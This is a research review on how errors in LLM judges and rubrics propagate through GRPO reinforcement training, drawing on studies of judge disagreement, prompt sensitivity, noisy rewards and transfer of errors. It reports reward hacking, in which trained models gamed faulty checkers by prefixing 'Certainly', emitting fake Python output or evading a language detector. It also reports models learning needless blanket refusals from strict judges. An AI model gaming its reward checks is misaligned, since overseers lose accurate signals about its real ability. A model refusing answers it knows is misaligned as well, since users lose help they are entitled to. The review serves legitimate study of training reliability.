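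In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether such disagreements can be used to repair a rubric. Five judges from three companies applied rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chat. A language model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using examples of the disputed answers. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

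On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect, so the judges' disagreement identified the clauses that affected their agreement. But the judges came no closer to the human experts' ratings. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

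The rewritten clauses made the judges converge on one reading, but apparently not the one the experts intended. The rewrite reduced the ambiguity but may not have removed the specification error. The rewriting model had no human ratings to show which reading was intended.

Judges may agree even where the rubric gives no guidance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared the marks that language models and human examiners gave to answers to three essay questions from the Thai bar exam. The models tended to agree on points where the rubric was silent and examiners could legitimately differ. This was partly because the models used a narrower range of marks, with a typical spread of 0.71 against 1.32 for the examiners. A developer who checks a rubric only by comparing several models could therefore miss gaps in it.

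### The judge's discretion

When principles conflict, whoever applies them has to choose. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom to choose *alignment discretion*, by analogy with judicial discretion. They check which of two possible answers to a request each principle favours. There is *consensus* if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either. Conflict and indifference leave room for discretion, while consensus does not.

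They applied this scheme to two collections of human preferences used in safety training, with 21 principles drawn from an earlier public consultation. They used GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. For these pairs, the researchers counted how often the human annotators sided with each principle and derived an implicit ranking of the principles. The weights in a rubric make such a ranking explicit, although in the example above a criterion with a lower weight could still prevail because it was easier to meet.

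Annotators sometimes went against a consensus among the principles as well, in 28.9 per cent of such cases in one collection and 14.4 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That is harsh, because the annotators had never been given the 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misread some of them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the text. If the annotators had been given the principles, choices against a clear consensus would be judge errors, but choices made where the principles conflict would not, since the text permits either answer.

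Some methods choose between conflicting principles at random. According to Anthropic's account of its constitutional training, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model picks one principle at random each time it compares two answers. If two principles favor different answers, the model's preference can depend on which principle it picked.

### Sensitivity to rewording

Rewording a rubric can also change a judge's verdict, even when the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small commercial models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked them whether each agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version kept the original's force, scope and exceptions.

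The researchers measured how often a judge changed its verdict when given an identical prompt, and subtracted this from the rate of changed verdicts after rewording. The remaining effect was as high as 9.1 per cent. Moving the exceptions into a section at the beginning was the most disruptive change for three of the four judges. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction.

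Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. That is hard to accept because the figures for the lenient policy are several times larger. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no effect of rewording beyond its ordinary inconsistency.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect with mostly older models. Agreement was 0.89 when a judge received the same prompt repeatedly, but averaged 0.40 across five wordings. People who received the different wordings reached 0.80. But not all the wordings were strictly equivalent. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. When people rated how far pairs of prompts required the same task, the average was 76 out of 100.

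A judge's scores can depend on the numbers attached to a rubric's levels as well as on the descriptions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment that reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the new scores, converted back to the original scale, agreed with the original scores no better than a repeat of the test did, and in many they agreed less.

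A judge may also respond too little to a change in meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small language model to reverse the meaning of HealthBench criteria. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8 per cent of pairs in one set and 32.2 per cent in another. The paper treats every unchanged verdict as a failure, but some may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both a criterion that requires it to recommend seeing one and a criterion that requires it to advise against seeing one.

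In training, a judge normally sees only one wording of each criterion, so any effect of that wording recurs each time the question comes up and can become a systematic error instead of averaging out. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) proposes converting the rubric into a fixed scoring specification before marking begins. This kept scores relatively stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria. Fixing an interpretation in advance makes the judge more consistent, but the rubric's author still has to check that the interpretation is right.

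### Criteria drift

That check assumes that the author already knows what they want. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for a model's answers and asks them to grade some answers themselves. In a user study, the researchers observed what they call *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers people had seen, so they could not have written them all in advance.

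Whoever wrote the two-criterion rubric about summer might discover that they prefer three sentences only after reading a few one-sentence answers. If they then add a criterion for detail and forget to remove the earlier one for brevity, drift makes the rubric contradict itself. Drift can also make a rubric out of date without any change to its text, because the intended criterion has changed. Training adds to the difficulty because the student's answers change as it learns, so by the end the judge may be applying the rubric to kinds of answers that the rubric's author had never seen when writing it.

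## How does a wrong criterion change what the student does?

A wrong criterion affects the student only by changing the scores of answers the student writes. For example, the first summer rubric gave half its points for the false claim about distance.

### One update on the summer question

Suppose the student writes eight answers, all of them clear. Two mention the tilt but name distance as the cause, so they score 1.0. The other six are correct and score 0.5. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. Dividing each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives the answer's *advantage*, the number that GRPO uses to adjust the student:

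| Answers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 that name distance | 1.0 | (1.0 − 0.625) / 0.217 ≈ +1.73 |
| 6 that are correct | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.625) / 0.217 ≈ −0.58 |

The update makes the two wrong answers more probable and the six correct ones less probable, and each wrong answer has three times the effect of a correct one. A correct rubric, which scores the right cause 1 and the wrong cause 0, would produce advantages of −1.73 for the wrong answers and +0.58 for the correct ones, so the distance criterion exactly reverses the update.

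GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, because the score doesn't show which words earned the points. In the two wrong answers, this makes the clear sentences and the mention of the tilt more probable, along with the false cause.

A single update changes the student only slightly. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used settings that stop pushing a word once it has become 28 per cent more probable or 20 per cent less. But the question comes up again, and the changes add up. If the student then names distance in four answers out of eight, those answers get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1. At six out of eight, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so training pushes each remaining correct answer down harder than it pushes each wrong one up. When all eight answers name distance, every advantage is zero, so further training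 on this question does nothing to correct the student, which now gives the wrong answer almost every time.

Giving the wrong criterion fewer points may not help. If the wrong answers scored 0.51 instead of 1.0, the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the gap's size. A low weight protects the student only when other criteria create larger differences within the group. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, so a smaller gap produces a smaller update.

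If all eight answers are correct and clear, they all score 0.5, so the wrong criterion has no effect. A student that names distance in 1 per cent of its answers will do so at least once in about 8 per cent of groups of eight. If it names distance in 10 per cent of its answers, this rises to 57 per cent of groups. When only one answer in a group contains the error, its advantage is +2.65, compared with −0.38 for each of the other seven. An error can therefore go unrewarded for a long time and then spread quickly.

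In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a faulty checking program that accepted any answer containing the word "python". One model never wrote the word during training, so training never reinforced it, and the model learned much as it did with a correct checker.

### Random errors and the factor J

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other property of the question or answer, such as whether it contains a particular word.

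Random scoring errors partly cancel out over many updates, unlike the systematic error caused by a wrong criterion. Suppose the rubric is correct, but the judge randomly swaps the scores of right and wrong answers in one group out of five. On average, one update in five on the summer question is then reversed, as above, and the other four favour the tilt. Under the distance criterion, every update favours the wrong answer.

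A short calculation shows how much of the training signal survives random errors. Suppose the reward is either 1 or 0. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge rewards, and *b* the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it does not reward. Then:

- a correct answer earns 1 − b on average
- a wrong answer earns a on average
- the difference is J = 1 − a − b

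Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same relation as a single formula:

average reward = (1 − a − b) × true reward + a

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a (the false acceptance rate) and leaves the true reward multiplied by J (1 minus both error rates). If the judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, J is 0.7. A correct answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the signal still favours correct answers, but at 70 per cent of its full strength. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength again.

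J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more. The same subtraction works for partial scores, and on the summer question it gives 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of training. They write p for the share of the student's answers that are wrong, and derive

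rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive while the student gives both right and wrong answers, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the student drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In this theory, a judge with random errors and a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

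### What an average hides

The derivation assumes that the error rates are the same for every question and answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real judges break this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a judge more likely to accept an answer.

Imagine a collection of questions in which 95 per cent have sound rubrics and a J of 0.7. The other 5 per cent have rubrics with an error like the distance criterion. On those questions the judge accepts 95 per cent of the wrong answers and rejects 90 per cent of the correct ones, so J is 1 − 0.95 − 0.90 = −0.85. If the student is right equally often in both parts, the value for the whole collection is

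0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × (−0.85) = 0.665 − 0.0425 ≈ 0.62

GRPO compares answers only within each question, so on 5 per cent of the questions the average update pushes the student the wrong way, and the sound rubrics do not correct it. A developer who measures only the overall error rates would find a J of 0.62, expect somewhat slow but successful training, and miss this problem.

The student's overall accuracy could hide the problem too. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 90 per cent on the questions with sound rubrics and falls from 60 per cent to zero on the rest. Overall accuracy still rises, from 60 to 85.5 per cent. (This leaves out any effect that training on one question has on the answers to another.)

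An average can also hide a pattern among the answers to a single question. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one except those that name distance. If these make up 10 per cent of the wrong answers at first, J is 0.9. Training removes the other wrong answers but not these, so their share of the wrong answers grows. The false acceptance rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0, although the rubric and the judge have not changed. A value of J measured before training describes only the answers the student was giving then.

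### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner and colleagues tested random errors on MBPP, a collection of short programming problems with three tests each. The student, Qwen3 8B, wrote programs in groups of 16 for each of 374 training problems, and the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed. In a chosen share of the groups, the researchers turned every pass into a failure and every failure into a pass. They made a new random choice each time a problem came up. Afterwards, they used correct tests to measure the student on 90 other problems.

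The student scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct rewards. When rewards were reversed in up to 20 per cent of groups, its score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890, and at 30 per cent it was two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20 per cent, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

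These results broadly agree with the theory. Reversing a group reverses its advantages, so if a share p of the groups is reversed, the average update is the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is the value of J when both error rates equal p. With 30 per cent of the groups reversed, J is 0.4, and the student still learned almost everything. At 40 per cent, where J is 0.2, its best score was about 8 points below the best with correct rewards. At 50 per cent, where J is 0, it was about 30 points below. The student still improved on its starting score at 50 per cent. One likely reason is that the researchers did not reverse a fixed penalty for answers without a code block.

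Errors at the same rate can do more damage when they affect individual programs rather than whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the test results of individual programs at a rate of 10 per cent, the student's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups at that rate and 0.900 with correct rewards. Group errors either reverse the ranking of a group's answers or leave it intact, whereas errors on individual programs scramble it. The comparison includes only two runs with individual errors.

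Other experiments found larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Rate or Fate?*, a student trained on coding tasks scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with random errors in the reward. They still did worse than models trained with correct rewards even when they wrote many more answers per question, contrary to the prediction that enough computation would close the gap.

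Gupta and Joshi offer a partial explanation for such losses. The prediction of full recovery holds only if nothing else restrains the student. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and learning then settles at a level that depends on J. Training budgets are also limited, so a student that learns slowly may stop before it catches up.

### Errors that the student can learn to use

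Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on a task with known answers, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. A program determined the reward by comparing the model's final number with the correct one, and they built a different error into the program for each run. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved on a single attempt.

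| Checking program | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts numbers less than 10 per cent off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
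| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, even at an error rate of 50%. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the program rejected half of its correct answers, which is a substantial loss even though the paper calls the effect a delay. Systematic false acceptances did far more harm.

When beginning an answer with "Certainly" earned the reward, both models learned to do so and stopped improving too early. Their arithmetic was still mostly sound, but once every answer earned the reward, training no longer favoured the correct ones. The program that accepted near misses had a similar effect. By about step 50, the student had learned to get close to the right answer, so the program was accepting almost every wrong one.

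When the reward favored the word "python", both models lost nearly all their ability at the task. They wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up result, rather than just adding the word to an ordinary solution. The reward reinforced the whole way of answering that came with the word, which worked badly for arithmetic.

To predict which words would do this, Egashira and colleagues calculated a *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the word would have had under a correct checker. It is positive when these answers are better than average and negative when they are worse. They then trained one model for each of about 60 short phrases, using a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse. For example, the model trained on "reason step by" learned to repeat the question's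 instructions without ever answering, and its accuracy fell to 2 per cent. Common phrases with a positive value, such as "to the result", left accuracy at a middling level. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training and did little harm.

Naming distance as the cause of summer also has a negative conditional advantage, −1.73 in the group of eight above, but this error may not disappear when it is rare. The faulty programs in these experiments gave a correct answer the same reward as a wrong answer with the phrase, so a student that had learned to answer correctly could not raise its reward by changing. But the summer rubric gives the wrong answer twice the score of the correct one, so a rare error keeps its advantage whenever it appears. This follows from the arithmetic, but Egashira and colleagues did not test such rewards.

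A lower error rate can do more harm than a higher one. In one comparison, the program accepted near misses only above the correct number or only below it. This halved the range of accepted wrong answers, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than when the program accepted near misses on both sides. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

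The effect of an error also depends on how consistent it is. When the program accepted answers containing "python" only 80 per cent of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50 per cent the student no longer exploited the error. Errors in a rubric are likely to be consistent, because a judge that follows the rubric repeats them every time.

Patterns of error also arise without anyone planting them. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests on their programming problems with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The student's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The rewards from the smaller judge kept rising while the student's true score fell, as one would expect if the student was learning what the judge wrongly accepted. But they did only one run per judge and did not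 establish which errors were responsible.

### A checker that rejected English

In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checking program gave no reward to any answer in English, even a correct one. At first it rejected nearly every correct answer. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but after a longer delay than with the other false rejections.

Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that stopped the program's language detector from classifying its answers as English. In both cases, the few answers that happened to pass provided enough contrast within their groups for the model to learn a way around the rule.

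Egashira and colleagues count this outcome as a delay because they measure only whether the final number is correct. But a user who asked in English doesn't want an answer in Chinese. False rejections can teach a student something unintended even when its accuracy recovers. If the student can't avoid rejection, as when a judge gives zero to every answer in some subject, it stops learning.

### Faulty tests that did little damage

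The errors in these experiments were mostly artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring false acceptances by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP problems with rewards from two different sets of tests. One set was the original tests, about three per problem, which some wrong programs passed. The other had about a hundred additional tests per problem. Zhang ran the training five times with each set, for 400 steps each time, and chose the main analyses in advance.

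Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Zhang identified 77 problems with leaky tests this way. During training with the original tests, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded programs for those problems were false acceptances, compared with 2.1 per cent for the other problems.

Yet on 292 new problems, the model trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching difference in ability.

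Not all the false acceptances were real errors, because the additional tests were also faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 and confirmed that 47.57 per cent were wrong programs. In 11.9 per cent of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was a false acceptance, so GRPO reinforced only those. The share of false acceptances stayed flat, though it should have grown if the student had been learning to exploit the tests. It did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families either. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing errors and did not teach new ones.

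Two aspects of the experiment probably limited the harm. When right and wrong programs both passed, they earned the same reward, so the update did not favour the wrong ones. The wrong programs also shared no simple feature comparable to the word "python". On the problem with the most confirmed errors of this kind, all 55 wrong programs were different.

The small gap is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because both versions improved by less than 3 points on the new MBPP problems, which left little learning for the faulty tests to spoil. An average over all the new problems can also hide damage limited to some of them, as in the 5 per cent example. Zhang looked separately at new problems whose original tests were leaky, and on these the model trained with the original tests did 1.60 points worse. In a second model family, however, the model trained with the original tests did 1.39 points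 better, so the result remains unsettled.

### Where the experiments disagree

The three papers' main findings appear to conflict. Plesner and colleagues found that students tolerate many errors, Egashira and colleagues found that some errors destroy a student's ability, and Zhang found persistent errors that did almost no measurable harm. Gupta and Joshi attribute most such conflicts to differences in the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time, so the student could learn nothing from them. In Egashira and colleagues' study, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, while each leak in Zhang's tests let wrong programs pass on only one problem.

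This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments also differ in task, model and length of training. The model can matter a great deal. In a study by other researchers that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of the questions, against 76 with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, even though J was still positive. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the more reassuring results may not hold for other models.

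Most of this evidence comes from programs that check a final answer or run tests. Unlike these programs, rubrics give partial credit, and a false criterion can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Egashira and colleagues leave rubric-based rewards to future work. In one direct test by Gupta and Joshi, training on rubrics with negated criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics caused a more gradual decline. They attribute the difference to J being negative in the first case and small but positive in the second.

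Negating the criteria is a much cruder error than one false criterion in an otherwise sensible rubric. A closer test of the 5 per cent example would put false criteria into a small, fixed share of the rubrics and measure the student on only the questions those rubrics cover, but none of the three experiments did this.

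## Which of a judge's errors reach questions the student never trained on?

In the 5 per cent example above, each wrong rubric harmed only the answers to its own question. Whether real errors spread further depends on what they are about. An error about a single answer rewards one mistake on one question, such as naming the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause of summer. An error about a kind of question recurs on every question with some recognisable feature, and an error about the form of an answer can recur on any question. The evidence so far suggests that students mostly memorise single rewarded mistakes without applying them elsewhere, but extend the other two kinds of error to new questions.

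Most of this evidence comes from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. A typical run applied GRPO for 120 steps to 750 questions from one of three public collections. They then tested the student on about 750 other questions.

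The study used no rubrics. The judge was usually a language model about the student's size, which was given a question and an answer and had to judge only whether the answer was correct. Other runs used an answer key, a much stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 5.5) or graders with errors that the researchers had planted.

### How strict was the judge?

The judge output yes or no, and the researchers used the probability of "yes" as the score. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained students' answers, including many wrong ones, and the students trained with it learned to answer every question. To teach students to abstain, the researchers raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 50 or 35 per cent of those answers. They also used a setting at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key. For Llama, this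 setting was less strict than the other two.

A high threshold makes false rejections unavoidable. If a share r of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/r of the right ones. Llama was right 83 per cent of the time on PopQA, a collection with recurring types of question such as "What is the capital of X?". A judge that accepts 35 per cent of Llama's answers must therefore reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58 per cent, of the right ones, no matter how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

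The judge still determines which right answers those are. At the 35 per cent setting, the Qwen judge accepted only answers that scored above 0.98. It scored "Rome" 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected an answer it rated as almost certainly correct.

### Single answers

Students learned some wrong answers that a lenient judge rewarded. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9 per cent of the effect transferred (95 per cent interval 4 to 14 per cent).

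In another test, the grader's errors followed no pattern that a student could learn. The grader rewarded 35 per cent of all possible wrong answers, selected by a hash function, which turns text into an effectively random number. After training, 83 to 85 per cent of the students' wrong answers on the training questions were ones the grader rewarded. On new questions the figure was 35 to 36 per cent, which is what chance would produce.

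The rewarded mistakes were answers the students already gave before training. If Llama had given a particular wrong answer in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts before training, it settled on that answer in 20.7 per cent of cases when the grader rewarded it and in 0.5 per cent when the grader did not. Students settled on these answers when the same question came up again in training. Extra training steps that didn't repeat the question had little effect.

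Correct verdicts about single answers transferred just as poorly to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with the untrained student using a simple rule, which was to sample 32 answers to every question and abstain where the fewest samples agreed. On a scale from 0 to 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. On new questions, the graders' information about the answers helped students correct about one more answer in a hundred.

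According to Yue and Vance, both results occur because a reward can only select among answers the student already gives, and no grader is present when the student answers a new question. The student can then rely only on its own confidence and what it has learned about kinds of questions.

### Twelve answers about capitals

The clearest case of an error about a kind of question concerns the capitals of states that no longer exist. The 750 PopQA training questions included 17 of these, and Llama answered 12 correctly. The Qwen judge at its 35 per cent setting rejected 11 of the 12. The researchers then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones. Before training, its usual answer was right for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it replied "I don't know" for 98 per cent of those 187 capitals, but for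 only 1 per cent of the present-day ones.

GRPO explains why training pushes the student to refuse. If seven of eight answers say "Rome" and the judge rejects them, the single "I don't know" gets a large advantage, as any lone high-scoring answer would, and training makes "Rome" less probable. If the judge accepts "Rome", the refusal becomes less probable instead. This explains the effect on the training questions but not on unseen ones, where the student must have applied something it had learned about that kind of question.

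Strictness alone caused part of the loss. Yue and Vance trained other students with the answer key plus random rejections, until they abstained as often as the judges' students. When asked about the capitals of former states, these students refused 50 per cent of the questions for Llama and 19 per cent for Qwen. Students trained with four different judges at the 35 per cent setting refused 89 to 98 per cent for Llama and 53 to 82 per cent for Qwen.

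To test whether the twelve answers were responsible, the researchers copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list, trained students with the list in place of the judge, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. They used a mild list from the Qwen judge at the setting that matched the answer key, and a strict list from a Mistral judge at the 35 per cent setting. The table gives the percentage of known, unseen former-state capitals that the students refused.

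| Rejected among the twelve | Llama, mild list | Llama, strict list | Qwen, strict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | not run | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | not run | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 90 | 97 | 76 |

With the mild list, switching the twelve verdicts from accept to reject raised average refusal from 5 to 90 per cent, although the students abstained on only 6 to 8 per cent of new PopQA questions overall. Refusal was 0, 1 and 13 per cent in the three runs with the twelve accepted, and 79, 93 and 100 per cent in the three with them rejected. Results were noisier with the strict list, where refusal was still 54 per cent in one of the two Llama runs with none of the twelve rejected.

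To limit its refusals to one kind of question, the student also needed the grader to treat similar questions differently. When a grader rejected eight of the twelve but also two thirds of the other capitals that Llama knew, Llama refused most capitals of both former and present-day states. Even with the judges, Llama's refusals extended beyond former states. In an earlier test with little-known present-day places, Llama students trained with the strict Qwen judge refused 80 per cent of the capitals they had known, compared with 63 per cent after random rejections. They may have learned a category something like "a place that is not a familiar country", which nobody had specified.

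Yue and Vance wrote the list of former states after noticing the judges' rejections, so they looked for a second kind of loss on 2,569 fresh questions. The judges had often rejected right answers to "In what country is X?". Llama students trained with these judges refused 83 per cent of the fresh country questions that Llama had answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42 per cent for students trained with random rejections and 3 per cent for those trained with the answer key. At the milder setting that matched the answer key, however, this second loss was no greater than with random rejections.

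### A loss that averages hide

The students often refused to name former-state capitals that their judges would have accepted. At the 35 per cent setting, the Llama students refused 62 to 95 per cent of these. The judge OLMo-2 would have rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. The Llama student it trained refused 89 per cent of the former-state capitals and 5 per cent of the present-day ones. Llama seems to have learned a rule of refusing questions about former states from judges that only rejected those answers more often. Qwen did so less consistently, and usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge would have rejected.

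This loss does not show up in accuracy or in the overall rate of abstention. At the 35 per cent setting, the judges' students refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while students trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same rate of abstention. The judges shifted refusals towards certain kinds of question without increasing their number. Even at the milder setting that matched the answer key, where Llama's average reward was almost the same as with the lenient judge, students of the Qwen judge refused an average of 42 per cent of the former-state capitals. Single runs ranged from 10 to 68 per cent.

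Training had much less effect on what the students could recall than on whether they answered. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama students trained with the strict Qwen judge gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the questions they had refused to answer.

When false rejections fall on every kind of question, a student can learn to refuse everything and also become less accurate when forced to answer. On NQ-open, another of the three collections, the answer key contained only short reference answers, and grading against it rejected 37 to 39 per cent of right answers. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the student answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, these students were right on 4 per cent of new questions, compared with 26 per cent for the untrained student.

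### Replacing the judge with a jury or a vote

A jury of judges did not prevent the loss. Yue and Vance trained students on the majority verdict of five judges, again set to accept 35 per cent of answers. The jury separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. The students refused 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the former-state capitals. The judges came from different companies but often rejected the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from another study, in which nine judges were worth about two independent votes. A more lenient jury would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train students with it.

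They had more success with a grader that uses no outside knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the student. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct; otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Averaged over two students and three collections, grading with this vote gave results 0.2 points below grading with the answer key, with an interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The students refused only 9 per cent (Qwen) and 11 per cent (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states, because their samples from before training had mostly agreed on an answer.

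The vote fails when the student is confidently wrong. Qwen on TriviaQA, the third collection, scored 3.4 points below the answer-key result because its answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47 per cent of the time. Requiring 27 agreeing samples solved the problem, but finding out that a higher number is needed takes some labelled answers. Likewise, if a student named distance as the cause of summer in 20 of its 32 answers, that error would be marked correct.

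Length of training may matter too. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that used the model's current majority answer as the answer key throughout training, which collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. Yue and Vance fixed the vote before training and stopped after 120 steps, so their result does not show that voting is safe in longer training.

### The form of an answer

The form of answers transferred to new questions more strongly than most judges' opinions did. In one test, the grader accepted right answers and 80 per cent of wrong answers of at least five words, and long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs. The table compares this error with others by their transfer, which is the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions. A transfer of 1 means the error was just as strong on new questions.

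| Error in the grader | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by the hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Copies a strict judge's rejections | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on eight types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

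In the table, false acceptances and false rejections each include cases of low and high transfer. Yue and Vance tested directly whether false rejections transfer more than false acceptances and found no clear difference. Transfer seems to depend on whether the student can tell, from the question or from its own answer, when the judge will make the error.

A judge's preference for a particular form of answer can help the student. When Llama was trained with the OLMo judge, its answers to NQ-open questions roughly doubled in length and became full sentences. Of the questions it had got wrong before training and still answered afterward, it now got about a third right. But in one run with a smaller student and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the student answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

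### Support and counter-evidence

Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements on three smaller students in a further 446 runs. The effect of rewarding wrong answers was again mostly limited to the questions where they were rewarded, and false rejections affected untrained questions less than they had in the larger students. Zhang's experiment with leaky programming tests independently supports the first result, since rewarding wrong programs hardly changed accuracy on new problems.

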